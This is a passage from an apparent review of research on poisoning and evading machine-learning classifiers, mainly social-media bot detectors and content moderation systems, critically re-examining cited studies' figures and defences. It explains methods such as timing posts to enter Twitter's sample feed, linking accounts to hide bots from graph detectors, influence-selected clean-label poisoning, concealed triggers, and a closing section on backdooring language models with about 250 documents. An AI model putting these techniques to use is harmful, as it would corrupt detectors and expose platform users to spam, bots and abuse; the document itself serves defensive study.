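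The description actually matches the 2019 survey by Imam and Vassilakis, which Kantartopoulos and colleagues cite elsewhere in the same review. The survey shows a spam tweet without spam words, telephone numbers or hashtags. Its account had a decent number of followers and friends, a photo and a profile description. The tweet had passed Twitter's detector and, according to the survey, "could be used for retraining". The 2020 paper presents this possibility as a mark on the record.

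Imam and Vassilakis ran no experiment and do not show that Twitter ever trained on the tweet. They show two spam tweets, one that stayed up for more than 52 minutes and another for more than five hours, and attribute the delay to poisoned training data. A detector that was slow or inaccurate without any poisoning would have produced the same delay.

In another of their scenarios, spammers include a phone number in tweets that the platform catches as spam. Once the retrained detector treats phone numbers as a sign of spam, the spammers move the number into an image. Every label in this attack is correct, so checking labels would not stop it.

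### Getting into the sample

A stored account becomes training data only if the defender selects it. Facebook's developers relied on random sampling to make this unlikely, but that doesn't work if someone can influence the sample.

Researchers outside the companies often relied on Twitter's Sample API, a free feed that supplied 1% of all public tweets. Morstatter, Dani and colleagues (2016), in *Can One Tamper with the Sample API?*, showed that this sample was not truly random. Twitter selected the tweets whose IDs it had generated within a fixed ten-millisecond window of each second. A person cannot time a post that precisely, but a program can measure the delay between sending a tweet and its arrival, then adjust when it posts. In five trials of 100 tweets each, an average of 82% of the team's tweets reached the feed, compared with 1% normally.

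Suppose users publish a million tweets and a researcher collects the 1% sample, about 10,000, as a training set. A spammer who wanted 200 tweets in it would normally have to post about 20,000, but with this timing about 244 would be enough. The spammer would still not control the labels, and Morstatter and colleagues did not train a classifier on the altered feed. They suggested that Twitter add random bits to the time recorded in each tweet's ID, or generate the IDs in advance. Either change would have stopped the time of posting from determining whether a tweet was selected.

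### Five rounds of retraining

How much poison builds up depends on which old records the platform keeps. Suppose a platform starts with 50,000 clean records and retrains five times. Each round adds 10,000 records, including 200 fakes labelled genuine. The platform can train on all its records or only the newest 50,000.

| Round | False records so far | Poisoning rate, keeping everything | Poisoning rate, newest 50,000 only |
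|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.33% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.57% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 600 | 0.75% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.89% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1% | 2% |

After five rounds, both training sets contain the same 1,000 false records, but the second no longer contains any of the original clean records. Training on fresh data helps the classifier follow new behaviour, but it discards the records the defender had most reason to trust.

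The newest-only policy has an advantage if the attack ends. After five more rounds, its training set is clean again, whereas the platform that keeps everything still has 1,000 false records among 150,000, or 0.67%. If the attack continues, the poisoning rate under the keep-everything policy slowly approaches 2%. A third option is to keep the original 50,000 records permanently and add the newest 50,000. The poisoning rate then never rises above 1% and returns to zero five rounds after the attack ends, but half of the training data would describe increasingly outdated behaviour.

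These rates assume that the number of accepted fakes stays the same in each round. If each poisoned classifier accepted 25% more fakes than the last, the five rounds would add about 1,640 false records, raising the rates to 1.6% and 3.3%. Even at 1%, the false records could outnumber the correct labels for a rare type of account.

### Twelve periods of Russian tweets

Kantartopoulos and colleagues ran an experiment that looks like a test of repeated retraining. They divided their Russian troll tweets into 12 periods of equal volume, as if a defender were receiving the data in batches, and attacked the classifier in each period. The percentages in brackets in the table are the poisoning thresholds, meaning the share of records that the attacker relabelled or inserted.

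| Period | Accuracy on clean data | After relabelling | After insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 19% (1%) | 63% (10%) |
| 2 | 87% | 49% (1%) | 63% (10%) |
| 3 | 88% | 43% (10%) | 72% (10%) |
| 4 | 98% | 36% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| 5 | 37% | 37% (1%) | 83% (5%) |
| 6 | 84% | 44% (1%) | 59% (12%) |
| 7 | 81% | 36% (9%) | 40% (15%) |
| 8 | 85% | 54% (1%) | 52% (12%) |
| 9 | 98% | 51% (10%) | 47% (12%) |
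| 10 | 96% | 56% (10%) | 73% (10%) |
| 11 | 72% | 56% (1%) | 74% (10%) |
| 12 | 98% | 51% (5%) | 92% (5%) |
| Average | 83% | 44% (5%) | 67% (10%) |

On average, relabelling reduced accuracy from 83% to 44%, and insertion reduced it to 67%. The researchers concluded that an attacker should prefer relabelling when data arrive in batches, the reverse of their result for the whole dataset. Inserting 10% of records should shift the balance between the labels by about as much as relabelling 5%, because each relabelled record subtracts one from one label and adds one to the other. The gap in damage is therefore larger than expected from the amounts of poison.

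The stopping rule explains part of this gap. The relabelling attack continued until accuracy fell below 60%, so a low average was built into the design. The researchers describe no such rule for insertion.

The strangest result is in period 5, where the clean classifier was right only 37% of the time and inserting false records raised its accuracy to 83%. Kantartopoulos and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to different mixtures of malicious and benign records in each period. This could explain the result if the mixture also differed between the training and test records. Suppose fakes were a slight majority of the training records but 83% of the test records were legitimate. The inserted rows, all labelled legitimate, might have led the classifier to label every record legitimate, which would give 83% accuracy. Relabelling made no difference in this period, probably because accuracy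 was already below 60% and the attack stopped after its first step.

Period 5 was unusual. Excluding it raises the average loss from relabelling from 39 points to 43 and the average loss from insertion from 16 points to 22, so including it understates insertion's effect by more than a quarter.

Period 1 has the opposite problem, because relabelling only 1% of the records reduced accuracy from 78% to 19%. If there were two classes, swapping all of the poisoned classifier's answers would have made it 81% accurate, better than the clean one, so it could still tell the groups apart but had their labels reversed. Relabelling so few records should not reverse the labels. A mismatch between training and test data or a scoring mistake is more likely.

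Even if the figures are correct, they do not show how poison builds up. The researchers trained a new classifier for each period using only that period's data, so false records from period 1 were gone by period 2, and the attacker had to start again with direct access to the labels. No classifier labelled the data for the next one either. A test of the full process would need each period's classifier to choose the genuine examples for the next. As late as 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* listed gradual poisoning over several training cycles as a subject for future research.

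### Malware that passed as harmless

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, come closer to testing what happens when accepted fakes return as training data, although they worked with Windows programs instead of accounts. They used automatic tools to alter malicious programs so that they still worked but looked harmless to a classifier. EMBER, a widely used classifier made of boosted decision trees, accepted 98.35% of the 44,347 altered programs in their main collection. This figure overstates the effect of the alterations, because EMBER had flagged only 42.1% of the originals as malicious.

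The researchers then added altered programs, all falsely labelled harmless, to the training data of a new classifier. When these made up 0.5% of the data, the share of altered programs that evaded detection rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

Such a small amount was probably enough because altered programs are rare in clean training data. The tools may also leave common traces, such as added sections, which the classifier can learn to treat as harmless. The same could happen if one program creates fake accounts that share features real users seldom have.

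The researchers assigned the false labels themselves, but such mislabelling is plausible because a defender who had used EMBER's verdicts as labels would have marked nearly all of these programs harmless. The experiment tested only one retraining with a fixed amount of poison, so it does not show how the damage would develop over several rounds.

### When the order of records matters

The classifiers described so far learn from a whole collection at once. Others learn online, adjusting their weights slightly after each new record. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied such classifiers using streams of 400 records from four datasets, including spam email and simple images. Their attacker knew the entire stream in advance and could change a limited number of its records.

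The best records to attack depended on the step size, which scales the classifier's adjustment to each record. When the step size was constant, later updates gradually reduced the influence of earlier ones, so an attacker who wanted to damage the final classifier did best by changing records near the end. When the step size shrank in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the record's position, the first of 400 records had a step 400 times as large as the last, and the attacks concentrated on the beginning.

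The most effective method also depended on the attacker's aim. When the aim was to cause errors throughout the stream, changing some early records and then reinforcing the effect at regular intervals usually worked best overall. Simply flipping labels did less damage than the best of these attacks, even when the researchers chose the best result from flips at the beginning, at the end or at random positions.

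An attacker on a social network could not know which records other users would produce next, so these results describe a worst case. They also do not apply to a platform that periodically retrains on a complete collection, because the order of the records then normally has little effect. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend that no classifier depend heavily on a few records. One way to do this, which they did not test, is to average the weights from the second half of the stream. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri later found that under more realistic assumptions the attacker's success depends on how easy the classification problem is.

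### Poison in every round

Continual learning lies between these two approaches. The classifier receives data in rounds and updates its existing weights each time, often without keeping the old records. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) analysed methods that balance fitting the new data against staying close to the previous weights in each round. It found that whether a defender can guarantee that the classifier will approach the best possible one depends mainly on the type and frequency of the attack.

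| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| A fixed share of all rounds, shifting the data in a consistent direction | No general guarantee |
| A fixed share of all rounds, adding limited noise that averages to zero | The classifier still converges |
| A fixed share of all rounds, adding noise that grows without limit | No general guarantee |
| A limited number of rounds, with any amount of poison | Convergence with a suitable check |

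Suppose that a classifier has a single weight *w* and that the data in round *t* favour the value *m*<sub>t</sub>. The defender chooses the new weight by minimising its squared distance from *m*<sub>t</sub> plus *h* times its squared distance from the old weight, so a larger *h* keeps the new weight closer to the old one. This gives *w*<sub>t</sub> = (*m*<sub>t</sub> + *h w*<sub>t−1</sub>)/(1 + *h*). With *h* = 4, a single poisoned round moves the weight a fifth of the way towards the attacker's value. Each clean round then removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten clean rounds about 11% of the error from the poisoned round is left.

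If the attacker shifts the data by 0.1 in one of every five rounds, however, the weight ends up wrong by 0.02 on average. A larger *h* makes the weight move more slowly but does not change this average. To prevent this error, the defender would have to recognise the poisoned rounds and ignore them, but a consistent shift, such as one from a steady supply of look-alike accounts, can look exactly like a real change in users' behaviour.

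For occasional attacks, Hu and Duan propose comparing consecutive updates. A sudden large change may mean that the latest round is poisoned or that it is correcting damage from the round before. Their check removes the influence of earlier rounds to detect whether one of the latest two rounds contains an attack, then rejects the suspect data.

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) argues that even one poisoned round can be serious if the classifier keeps no old records. The attacker in that study needs access to the data stream only once and does not need to see the trained model. Most standard defences look for a few unusual records, but here poison can make up much of the round, so the clean records may look unusual instead. Other research, including *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), seeks guarantees against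 attackers who adapt while the model is still learning.

Hu and Duan's negative results apply to one family of methods and prove only that no guarantee is possible for some problems. They also assume that the defender can no longer consult old data. A platform that keeps a set of accounts carefully reviewed by people can test each new classifier on them before using it. Reviewers would need to add newly checked accounts regularly, because a classifier can do well on last year's fakes and still accept a new type that was labelled genuine in its training data.

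## Detectors that use connections between accounts

Most of the detectors described so far classify an account or post by its own record. Graph neural networks, such as the BotRGCN detector in Jin and Liao's tests, also use the records of connected accounts. Facebook's 2021 system used fixed summaries of those records, whereas a graph neural network learns from the training data how to combine an account's record with those of its neighbours. This makes an ordinary-looking profile less useful for hiding a bot, but it also lets someone change how an account is classified by adding or altering another account connected to it.

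### How neighbours affect the verdict

*My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023, not the team that studied Weibo) describes a common version of this kind of detector. The detector multiplies an account's own feature values by one set of learned weights. It then averages its neighbours' values, multiplies the average by other weights, and adds the results. The accounts a user follows and the user's followers can have separate weights.

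Suppose a simple detector gives each account a suspicion score based on its own features, then takes the midpoint between that score and the average score of its neighbours. It flags any account above 0.5. A bot that scores 0.6 and has two neighbours that each score 0.5 ends up at 0.55, so the detector flags it. If a new account scoring 0.1 links to the bot, the neighbours' average falls to 0.37 and the bot's result to 0.48. The detector no longer flags the bot, though its profile and posts haven't changed.

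With 50 neighbours averaging 0.5, the same new account would lower the result only to 0.546. In general, a new neighbour with score *s* lowers the average of *n* neighbours from *m* by (*m* − *s*)/(*n* + 1), so accounts with few links are the easiest to affect.

Many detectors repeat the averaging in a second layer. By then each neighbour's values already include those of its own neighbours, so a new account can affect a bot two links away.

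### Evasion on a "poisoned graph"

Adding an account to the network does not change the detector's weights. If the platform deletes the new account, the detector classifies the bot as it did before. The attack is therefore evasion, even though it works by adding data about a different account.

Inserting accounts becomes poisoning if the platform trains its next detector on the altered network. An inserted account linked to 20 labelled accounts, for example, would change the neighbour averages of all 20 without changing their labels. Counting only inserted accounts would therefore understate how much of the training data had changed.

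Three studies of attacks on graph detectors test evasion. Wang and colleagues leave the detectors unchanged and contrast their method with that of Kantartopoulos and colleagues, who trained on the altered data. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ROBCTRL*, repeatedly write of "poisoned" graphs but state that the detectors were trained on clean data. Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *BOCLOAK*, explicitly exclude poisoning. These results show how false connections affect a finished detector, but not what would happen after retraining. The Facebook experiment in *Friend or Faux* did corrupt the training data of a detector that used connections, but it changed randomly chosen labels and not the connections themselves.

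### One new account with one link

The 2023 attack hid a chosen bot by adding one account with one link, either to the bot or to one of the bot's direct neighbours. The attacker knew the surrounding network but not the detector's design or weights. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a substitute detector and used it to design the new account's profile so that the bot would look human. The new account also had to pass as human.

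They tested four graph detectors on Cresci-2015, which has 1,950 people and 3,351 bots, and on five parts of TwiBot-22 with about 50,000 accounts each. After the attack, the detectors classified about 95% of the target bots in Cresci-2015 as human, and 74% to 94% of those in TwiBot-22. The detectors recognised the new account as a bot in at most 0.06% of cases on Cresci-2015 and in 3% to 13% on TwiBot-22, though these last figures varied widely between runs.

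The paper does not report how many target bots the detectors missed before the attack, so the success rates may include bots that would have passed anyway. A further test suggests that they include many such bots. The researchers gave the new account the target bot's own feature values instead of a designed profile. Attaching a copy of a bot should not make the bot look much more human, yet the success rate on TwiBot-22 was still 74% to 86%. For the detector that the main attack had fooled least often, it rose slightly, from 73.7% to 74.9%.

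The designed profile helped to hide the new account. Detectors recognised 27% to 39% of the copies as bots. The choice of substitute detector also mattered. When the researchers used one that ignored the difference between following and being followed, the real detectors recognised 67% to 80% of the new accounts on TwiBot-22.

The profiles were still not entirely realistic. The new account had no followers and no text, and was at most 100 days old, but on TwiBot-22 its "status" count could be as high as 40,000. The paper defines this feature as the number of public lists that include the user, although the averages in TwiBot-22 look more like numbers of posts. If the feature does count posts, a 100-day-old account with a count of 40,000 would have posted an average of 400 times a day. The profile could also report following up to 5,000 accounts when the account had only one link in the network.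 A platform could catch such an account by comparing its profile with its actual connections.

### Two hundred controlled accounts

Yang and colleagues gave their attacker more accounts and the broader aim of making a detector misclassify a whole group of targets. The attacker could see all posts, profiles and connections, and some users' labels, but it could not see the detector. It controlled 200 bots and could add links only between those bots and other accounts.

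The researchers took 150 of the 200 from existing data and generated the other 50 with a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn noisy data back into realistic data. They added noise to the feature values of real users and had the model remove it, which produced slightly altered copies. The copies existed only as lists of numbers, and no one had opened accounts for them. Programs trained by reinforcement learning then chose which links to add, receiving a reward whenever a substitute detector misclassified a target.

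The added links equalled 4% of the existing links on TwiBot-20 and 15% on Cresci-15 (also called Cresci-2015). The table compares their effect with that of links added at random.

| Detector | TwiBot-20: accuracy before | Random links | Learned links | Cresci-15: accuracy before | Random links | Learned links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.1% | 78.2% | 71.9% | 91.8% | 89.2% | 63.2% |
| GAT | 85.5% | 85.4% | 54.1% | 92.0% | 89.3% | 48.2% |
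| GraphSAGE | 85.4% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| AirGNN | 72.7% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 94.4% | 90.5% | 45.2% |
| APPNP | 76.2% | 74.8% | 65.1% | 94.6% | 91.0% | 49.3% |
| SGC | 78.4% | 78.4% | 69.1% | 92.0% | 90.3% | 53.3% |

Choosing the links well clearly mattered for most detectors. The diffusion model mattered less, since adding the accounts it generated to the other bots lowered every detector's accuracy on TwiBot-20 by less than three more points.

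On MGTAB, a much denser network, the attack added 0.35% to the number of links and reduced accuracy by only two to three points on average. Yang and colleagues attribute this small loss to the large number of genuine links, which agrees with the averaging example. However, they used a single random seed for these results, and a later comparison in the same paper found different losses. In that comparison, a variant of the attack that groups similar accounts to speed up learning reduced accuracy by an average of 16 points on both Cresci-15 and MGTAB, compared with 41 points for Cresci-15 in the first set of results. The attack probably does real damage, but the amount of damage and the protection that a dense network offers are both uncertain.

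The attack's successes included both people flagged as bots and bots that passed as people, though a bot operator would want only the second.

### How much the network changed

Yang and colleagues concluded that the networks remained very similar after the attack, which is true of the large ones, such as TwiBot-20, but not of the small Cresci-15 network. In TwiBot-20, the average number of links per account rose from 1.97 to 2.01, and the largest connected group grew from 203,279 accounts to 203,478. In Cresci-15, the largest connected group grew from 1,275 accounts to 1,778, a 39% increase that a defender monitoring that figure would have noticed.

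Averages over a whole network can also hide large changes to a few accounts. Adding 4% to TwiBot-20's 227,979 links creates about 9,100 new ones. Divided evenly, that is about 46 for each controlled bot, while the average account in the dataset had about two links. The proportion of links between bots and real users also visibly increased.

Yang and colleagues report that the damage levels off as the attacker adds more links, but this depended on the dataset. On MGTAB-Large, a bigger and sparser version of MGTAB, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 71.6% when the attack increased the number of links by 2%, and was still 71.8% at 6%. On TwiBot-20, accuracy kept falling, from 79.1% with no added links to 75.1% at 2%, 70.0% at 4% and 66.0% at 6%.

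The levelling off on MGTAB-Large may result from using accuracy as the measure. About 73% of its labelled accounts are human, so a detector that labelled every account human would still be about 73% accurate. An attack that pushed a detector towards that answer would stop lowering its accuracy at about that level.

### Borrowing the neighbourhood of an undetected bot

Mukherjee and colleagues studied what an attacker could do without making real people follow a bot. Their attacker had the network and labels used for training, but did not know the detector's design and could not query it for scores. The attacker could see which accounts the platform removed and which it kept. In the experiments, this information came from a trained detector's predictions.

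The attack uses bots that the detector already misses as templates. It compares accounts' neighbourhoods by optimal transport, which measures how much one collection has to change to become another. For example, if one account's neighbours are one, two and three years old and another's are two, three and four, each age has to change by one year. If the second account's neighbours are seven, eight and nine, each age has to change by six years. The attack also compares other properties, such as how many links each neighbour has, and learns from labelled accounts how much weight to give each property. It then gives the target bot the template's most important connections.

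The limits prohibit new follows from humans and discourage implausible matches, such as pairing old, well-connected neighbours with new, isolated ones. Without the limit on implausible matches, the attack's success rate on TwiBot-22 fell from 94% to 55%.

In each test they attacked 50 bots that the detector had classified correctly. The next table shows the share that BotRGCN, generally the strongest of the five detectors, then classified as human when the attack was limited to one link. It also includes four established attacks on graph neural networks for comparison.

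| Dataset | Best rival, no limits | Best rival, same limits | BoCloak, same limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 98.5% | 4.3% | 99.3% |
| TwiBot-22 | 84.3% | 9.3% | 86.7% |
| BotSim-24, a simulated network | 57.2% | 2.0% | 58.2% |

The established attacks depended almost entirely on links that a bot's owner cannot create alone, so tests that let an attacker add any link greatly exaggerate the danger from those attacks.

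The comparison is uneven, though, because BoCloak also copies the template's profile features, apart from those tied to time, such as account age, while the rival methods mainly changed links. A bot with the profile of an undetected bot might evade detection with no new links, but the paper does not test this. The budget is also less strict than it seems, because the published algorithm counts only added links. In one example, a bot lost all five of its links and gained four new ones.

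### Whether the links can be obtained

On Twitter, anyone can follow a public account without its owner's agreement. In the 2023 attack, the new account only had to follow the target bot or one of its neighbours. Yang and colleagues' bots could also follow their targets freely on Twitter, but on a network with mutual friendships, each target would have to accept. Their detectors treated all links as the same type, so an unreturned follow counted as much as a friendship. A detector that gives less weight to unreturned follows should be harder to mislead in this way.

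BoCloak relies on follows from other bots, so the attacker doesn't need to get people to follow back. In an analysis of the TwiBot-22 attack, 95.8% of the weight in choosing templates went to accounts with bots among their followers. The method reproduces those follows, so the attacker must control those bots or pay their owners. This is plausible because people sell fake followers, but the bots providing the follows also have to avoid detection.

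Follows from real people would be harder to get. Jin and Liao's follow-back rate of 15.4% for TwiBot-22 bots implies that a bot would have to follow about 32 people to gain five followers. The 27 unreturned follows would also become part of the bot's neighbourhood, so the attacker could not add the five useful links without them.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that even one human follower can mislead a leading detector, and say this happens in 81.5% of cases. Their chart of TwiBot-22 shows 4,590 missed bots and 1,885 detected bots with at least one human follower, which would make the figure 71%. Either figure is a correlation, since the researchers did not add followers and measure the effect. People may be more willing to follow bots with convincing profiles, which a detector would also be more likely to miss.

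Some detectors are so weak that an attacker needs none of these methods. The researchers also added new bots to each network and connected them at random, again with no humans following them. The last three columns show how many of these bots BotRGCN classified as human.

| Dataset | Average links: bots | Average links: humans | 5 random links | 20 random links | BoCloak, up to 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
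| Cresci-2015 | 0.22 | 5.18 | 33.3% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| TwiBot-22 | 3.56 | 7.00 | 36.7% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| BotSim-24 | 19.23 | 59.12 | 3.3% | 22.0% | 47.5% |

The average number of links per account may explain this. In the two Twitter datasets, bots have fewer links than people, so an account with 20 links looks human whoever they lead to. In BotSim-24, 20 links are typical of a bot. Extra links also add little to BoCloak's advantage on the Twitter data, where one chosen link already worked about 98% of the time. On BotSim-24, its success rate against BotRGCN rose from 14.5% with one link to 67.5% with 20.

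BotRGCN, which was also weak in Jin and Liao's tests, had an F1 score of only 0.58 on TwiBot-22 before any attack, so evading it there is little evidence that an attacker could evade a platform's own system.

### Defences for graph detectors

Mukherjee and colleagues tested three defences from earlier research. GNNGuard removes links between accounts whose features are too different. GRAND randomly drops accounts during training and teaches the detector to give consistent answers despite the missing accounts. RobustGCN represents each account by a range of values instead of a single one, and gives less weight to neighbours whose values are uncertain. The table shows the share of previously detected bots that evaded BotRGCN after a BoCloak attack with up to five added links.

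| Dataset | No defence | GNNGuard | GRAND | RobustGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| TwiBot-22 | 94.0% | 90.0% | 93.7% | 88.3% |
| BotSim-24 | 99.3% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 66.2% |

The defences made a large difference only on BotSim-24, where two thirds of the bots still got past the best one. They also made the detector worse when there was no attack. Each defence lowered its F1 score on BotSim-24 from 0.96 to about 0.91. The defences helped less against newly created bots. RobustGCN reduced BoCloak's success rate on BotSim-24 from 47.5% to 40.7%.

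These results may underestimate GRAND and RobustGCN. The researchers attached both to the end of an existing detector, after it had mixed each account's information with its neighbours', so the false links had taken effect before either defence acted. A detector built around one of these methods from the start might resist the attack better. GNNGuard did act on the links first, but a template's connections may look similar enough to the target that GNNGuard keeps them.

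Yang and colleagues tested no purpose-built defence, but one of their six detectors, GraphSAGE, lost less than two points of accuracy on the two large networks. Random links did slightly more damage to it there than learned ones. They attribute its robustness to sampling only some of each account's neighbours, which discards many false links. This explanation is incomplete, because random sampling discards genuine links at the same rate. If 10 of an account's 100 links are false, a sample of 20 will contain two false ones on average, which is still 10%. GraphSAGE normally also keeps an account's own features separate from the neighbours' average, which may have protected it more. On Cresci-15, where most accounts had few links, its accuracy fell by 38.5 points.

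Yang and colleagues recommend that future defences examine groups of accounts instead of single ones. This could help against BoCloak, because a platform that identified one copied neighbourhood could search for the rest. To reduce this risk, BoCloak normally copies each template at most three times while others remain available. When the researchers removed this cap and used the best template every time, all the new bots evaded detection on Cresci-2015 and TwiBot-22, but their connections were nearly identical. Researchers could next test a search for repeated neighbourhoods, preferably on a detector retrained with some of the false links in its data.

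## Moderation of posts: poisoned text that looks ordinary

Platforms also classify individual posts, for example to find harassment. A classifier that reads only the words of a post cannot use the author's account age, followers or connections, so an attacker needs only text and labels to poison it. The attacker may also want to keep only a few particular comments online. *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack of this kind.

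### Comments that pull the classifier the wrong way

In the study by Enneifer and colleagues, the attacker wants specific misogynistic comments to pass as harmless. The researchers poisoned the training data by adding copies or paraphrases of comments it already contained. Many earlier attacks on text classifiers instead planted a special phrase in the poisoned records.

They chose these comments by their influence on the target comment. During training, each record moves the classifier's weights a little. A record is an "opponent" of the target if this movement makes the classifier more likely to get the target wrong. A method called TracIn estimates this influence from the gradients, which give the direction and size of each record's effect on the weights. At several points in training, it multiplies the record's gradient by the target's, weight by weight, and adds up the products. TracIn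 counts the record as an opponent if the total is negative.

Suppose a simple classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in a comment and converts the total into a probability of abuse. A total of 0 means 50%, and the target's total of 1.39 means 80%. A harmless comment in the training data shares two words with the target, and the classifier wrongly gives it a 60% probability of abuse. Training on that comment lowers the weight of each of its words by the error, 0.6, times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, each word loses 0.06, so the target's total falls by 0.12. After twelve such steps the total would be below zero and the target would pass. If the classifier had given the harmless comment only a 5% probability of abuse, this would take 139 steps. In practice both step counts would be higher, because the error shrinks as training goes on and other records push the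 weights back up.

The most useful records for the attacker are therefore comments that resemble the target, are labelled "harmless" and are hard for the classifier. These could include a comment that quotes an insult to condemn it, or an abusive comment that an annotator labelled harmless by mistake. Copying the mislabelled comment would multiply the error. A defender who rechecked the labels would find that comment but not the one condemning an insult, because the latter's label is correct.

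The attacker needs the training data and a trained classifier to calculate these influences. Public datasets make the training data easier to get. Enneifer and colleagues report that the attack also worked across different models, so the classifier doesn't have to be the platform's own. If the attacker adds comments that really are harmless, an honest moderator would give them the label the attacker wants, but the platform still has to select them for training.

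On two datasets, Enneifer and colleagues found that adding a small fraction of records to the training data could change how the classifier labelled a target comment, with almost no effect on other comments.

### Five comments out of two thousand

Suppose a platform tests each new classifier on 2,000 labelled comments, 200 of them misogynistic. The classifier gets 1,800 right, for an accuracy of 90%, and catches 140 of the misogynistic ones, for a recall of 70%. An attacker then gets five of those 140 past the classifier. Accuracy falls to 89.75% and recall to 67.5%. Both drops are smaller than the standard error from sampling the test comments, which is about 0.7 points for accuracy and 3.2 points for recall.

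If the attacker hasn't posted the five comments yet, the test set doesn't contain them, and neither score has to change at all.

Comparing the old and new classifiers comment by comment would be more sensitive, since both are tested on the same comments. Five changed verdicts on similar comments would be worth investigating even if accuracy stayed at 90%. In the word-weight example, the score of every comment containing the two shared words falls by 0.12 per step, so the scores of comments similar to the target are likely to fall too. Testers could write new comments about the people or topics most likely to attract abuse and check whether the classifier scores those comments lower after retraining.

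An average success rate is also a poor predictor of the result for any one comment. The target in the example started at 80%, but one that started at 99% would have a total of about 4.6 and need more than three times as many steps. An attacker who can reword the comment before posting it can start closer to the boundary, which combines poisoning with evasion.

### Human tweets in the bot class

*Adversarial Botometer* also used ordinary writing as poison. It put tweets by people, or generated tweets resembling them, into a detector's bot class. Najari and colleagues chose the human-written tweets that the detector was least likely to catch.

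Najari and colleagues trained a detector on human tweets labelled "bot". This is poisoning in the sense used here, and it resembles the Weibo attack that put ordinary users in the class of paid workers. But they did it to represent bots that post text written by people, and for such bots the label is correct. They then tested evasion by measuring how the detector classified the added tweets. Measuring the damage from poisoning would require comparing detectors trained with and without those tweets on other, untouched tweets. They report no such comparison and no poisoning rate.

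Najari and colleagues report probability distributions for three detectors, each trained on a different type of bot. The detector trained on commercial bots had the most trouble with tweets taken from people, followed by those trained on financial and political bots. The commercial detector was also the most likely to classify generated tweets as "bot". Najari and colleagues call this the worst performance of the three, although they had labelled those tweets "bot" themselves.

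### Poison with a trigger

In trigger-based poisoning, also called a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the classifier to connect a pattern, the trigger, with a chosen label. The white square that Khan and Abusager added to images was a trigger. In text, a trigger can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, distinguishes this from targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants errors on specific, unaltered examples. A trigger works on any number of future posts, including ones nobody had thought of during training, but every post has to contain it. A moderator who noticed the pattern could search for it in the posts and the training data.

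Searching the training data for the trigger phrase can fail to find poisoned examples. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes an attack on a classifier that labelled text positive or negative. The trigger was the title of a James Bond film, and adding 50 examples containing the title was enough to make the classifier label every negative test example with the title as positive. The researchers then replaced the title in the poisoned examples with other words, chosen by their effect on training. The classifier could still learn to treat the title as positive, although no poisoned example contained it.

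In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) tested triggers on a collection of hateful and harmless comments, with 7,703 for training and 2,000 for testing. They added a trigger to 2% of the training comments (about 154), all of which already had the label the attacker wanted, so they changed no labels. They picked these comments either at random or by taking the ones that were hardest for a substitute classifier to label correctly. Success is the share of test comments with the other label that switch to the attacker's label when the trigger is added. The table shows the results for BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often fine-tune (train further) to classify text. When trained without poisoned comments, it was 90.4% accurate.

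| Trigger | Success, random comments | Accuracy without trigger | Success, hardest comments | Accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | 0% | 86.0% | 100% | 88.7% |
| Added short words | 96.4% | 89.1% | 96.9% | 89.3% |
| Biblical style | 0% | 86.0% | 21.0% | 86.2% |

A fourth trigger, based on sentence structure, is left out here because its figures for random comments are identical to those for a set of film reviews, probably through a copying error.

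Choosing hard comments raised the average success rate from 42% to 68% across all the models, datasets and triggers in the study. As with opponents, the classifier learns little from a record it already gets right.

The jump from 0% to 100% for the added sentence is less convincing. An accuracy of exactly 86.0% with zero success also appears in 11 of the 16 results for RoBERTa, a model related to BERT. Most likely, 86% of the test comments had the same label and these classifiers gave that label to every comment. A trigger cannot change the output of such a classifier, however the attacker chose the training comments. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that trained properly, the added sentence already had 100% success when the attacker chose the comments at random.

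The zeros also suggest which label the attacker wanted. If a classifier always gives the more common label and never gives the attacker's, the attacker's label must be the rarer one. Hateful comments are usually the minority in such collections, so the trigger probably made harmless comments look hateful, the reverse of the example in the paper's introduction to the method. Such an attack could get other people's posts removed for containing a certain phrase, rather than protect abusive ones.

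With the Biblical style, the attack's success rate on the hate-speech data rose from 0% to about 60% as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 10%, or from about 39 comments to 770. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the number and share of poisoned comments rose together, so the effect of one can't be separated from the effect of the other.

### Number or share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The poison was meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size,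 although 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

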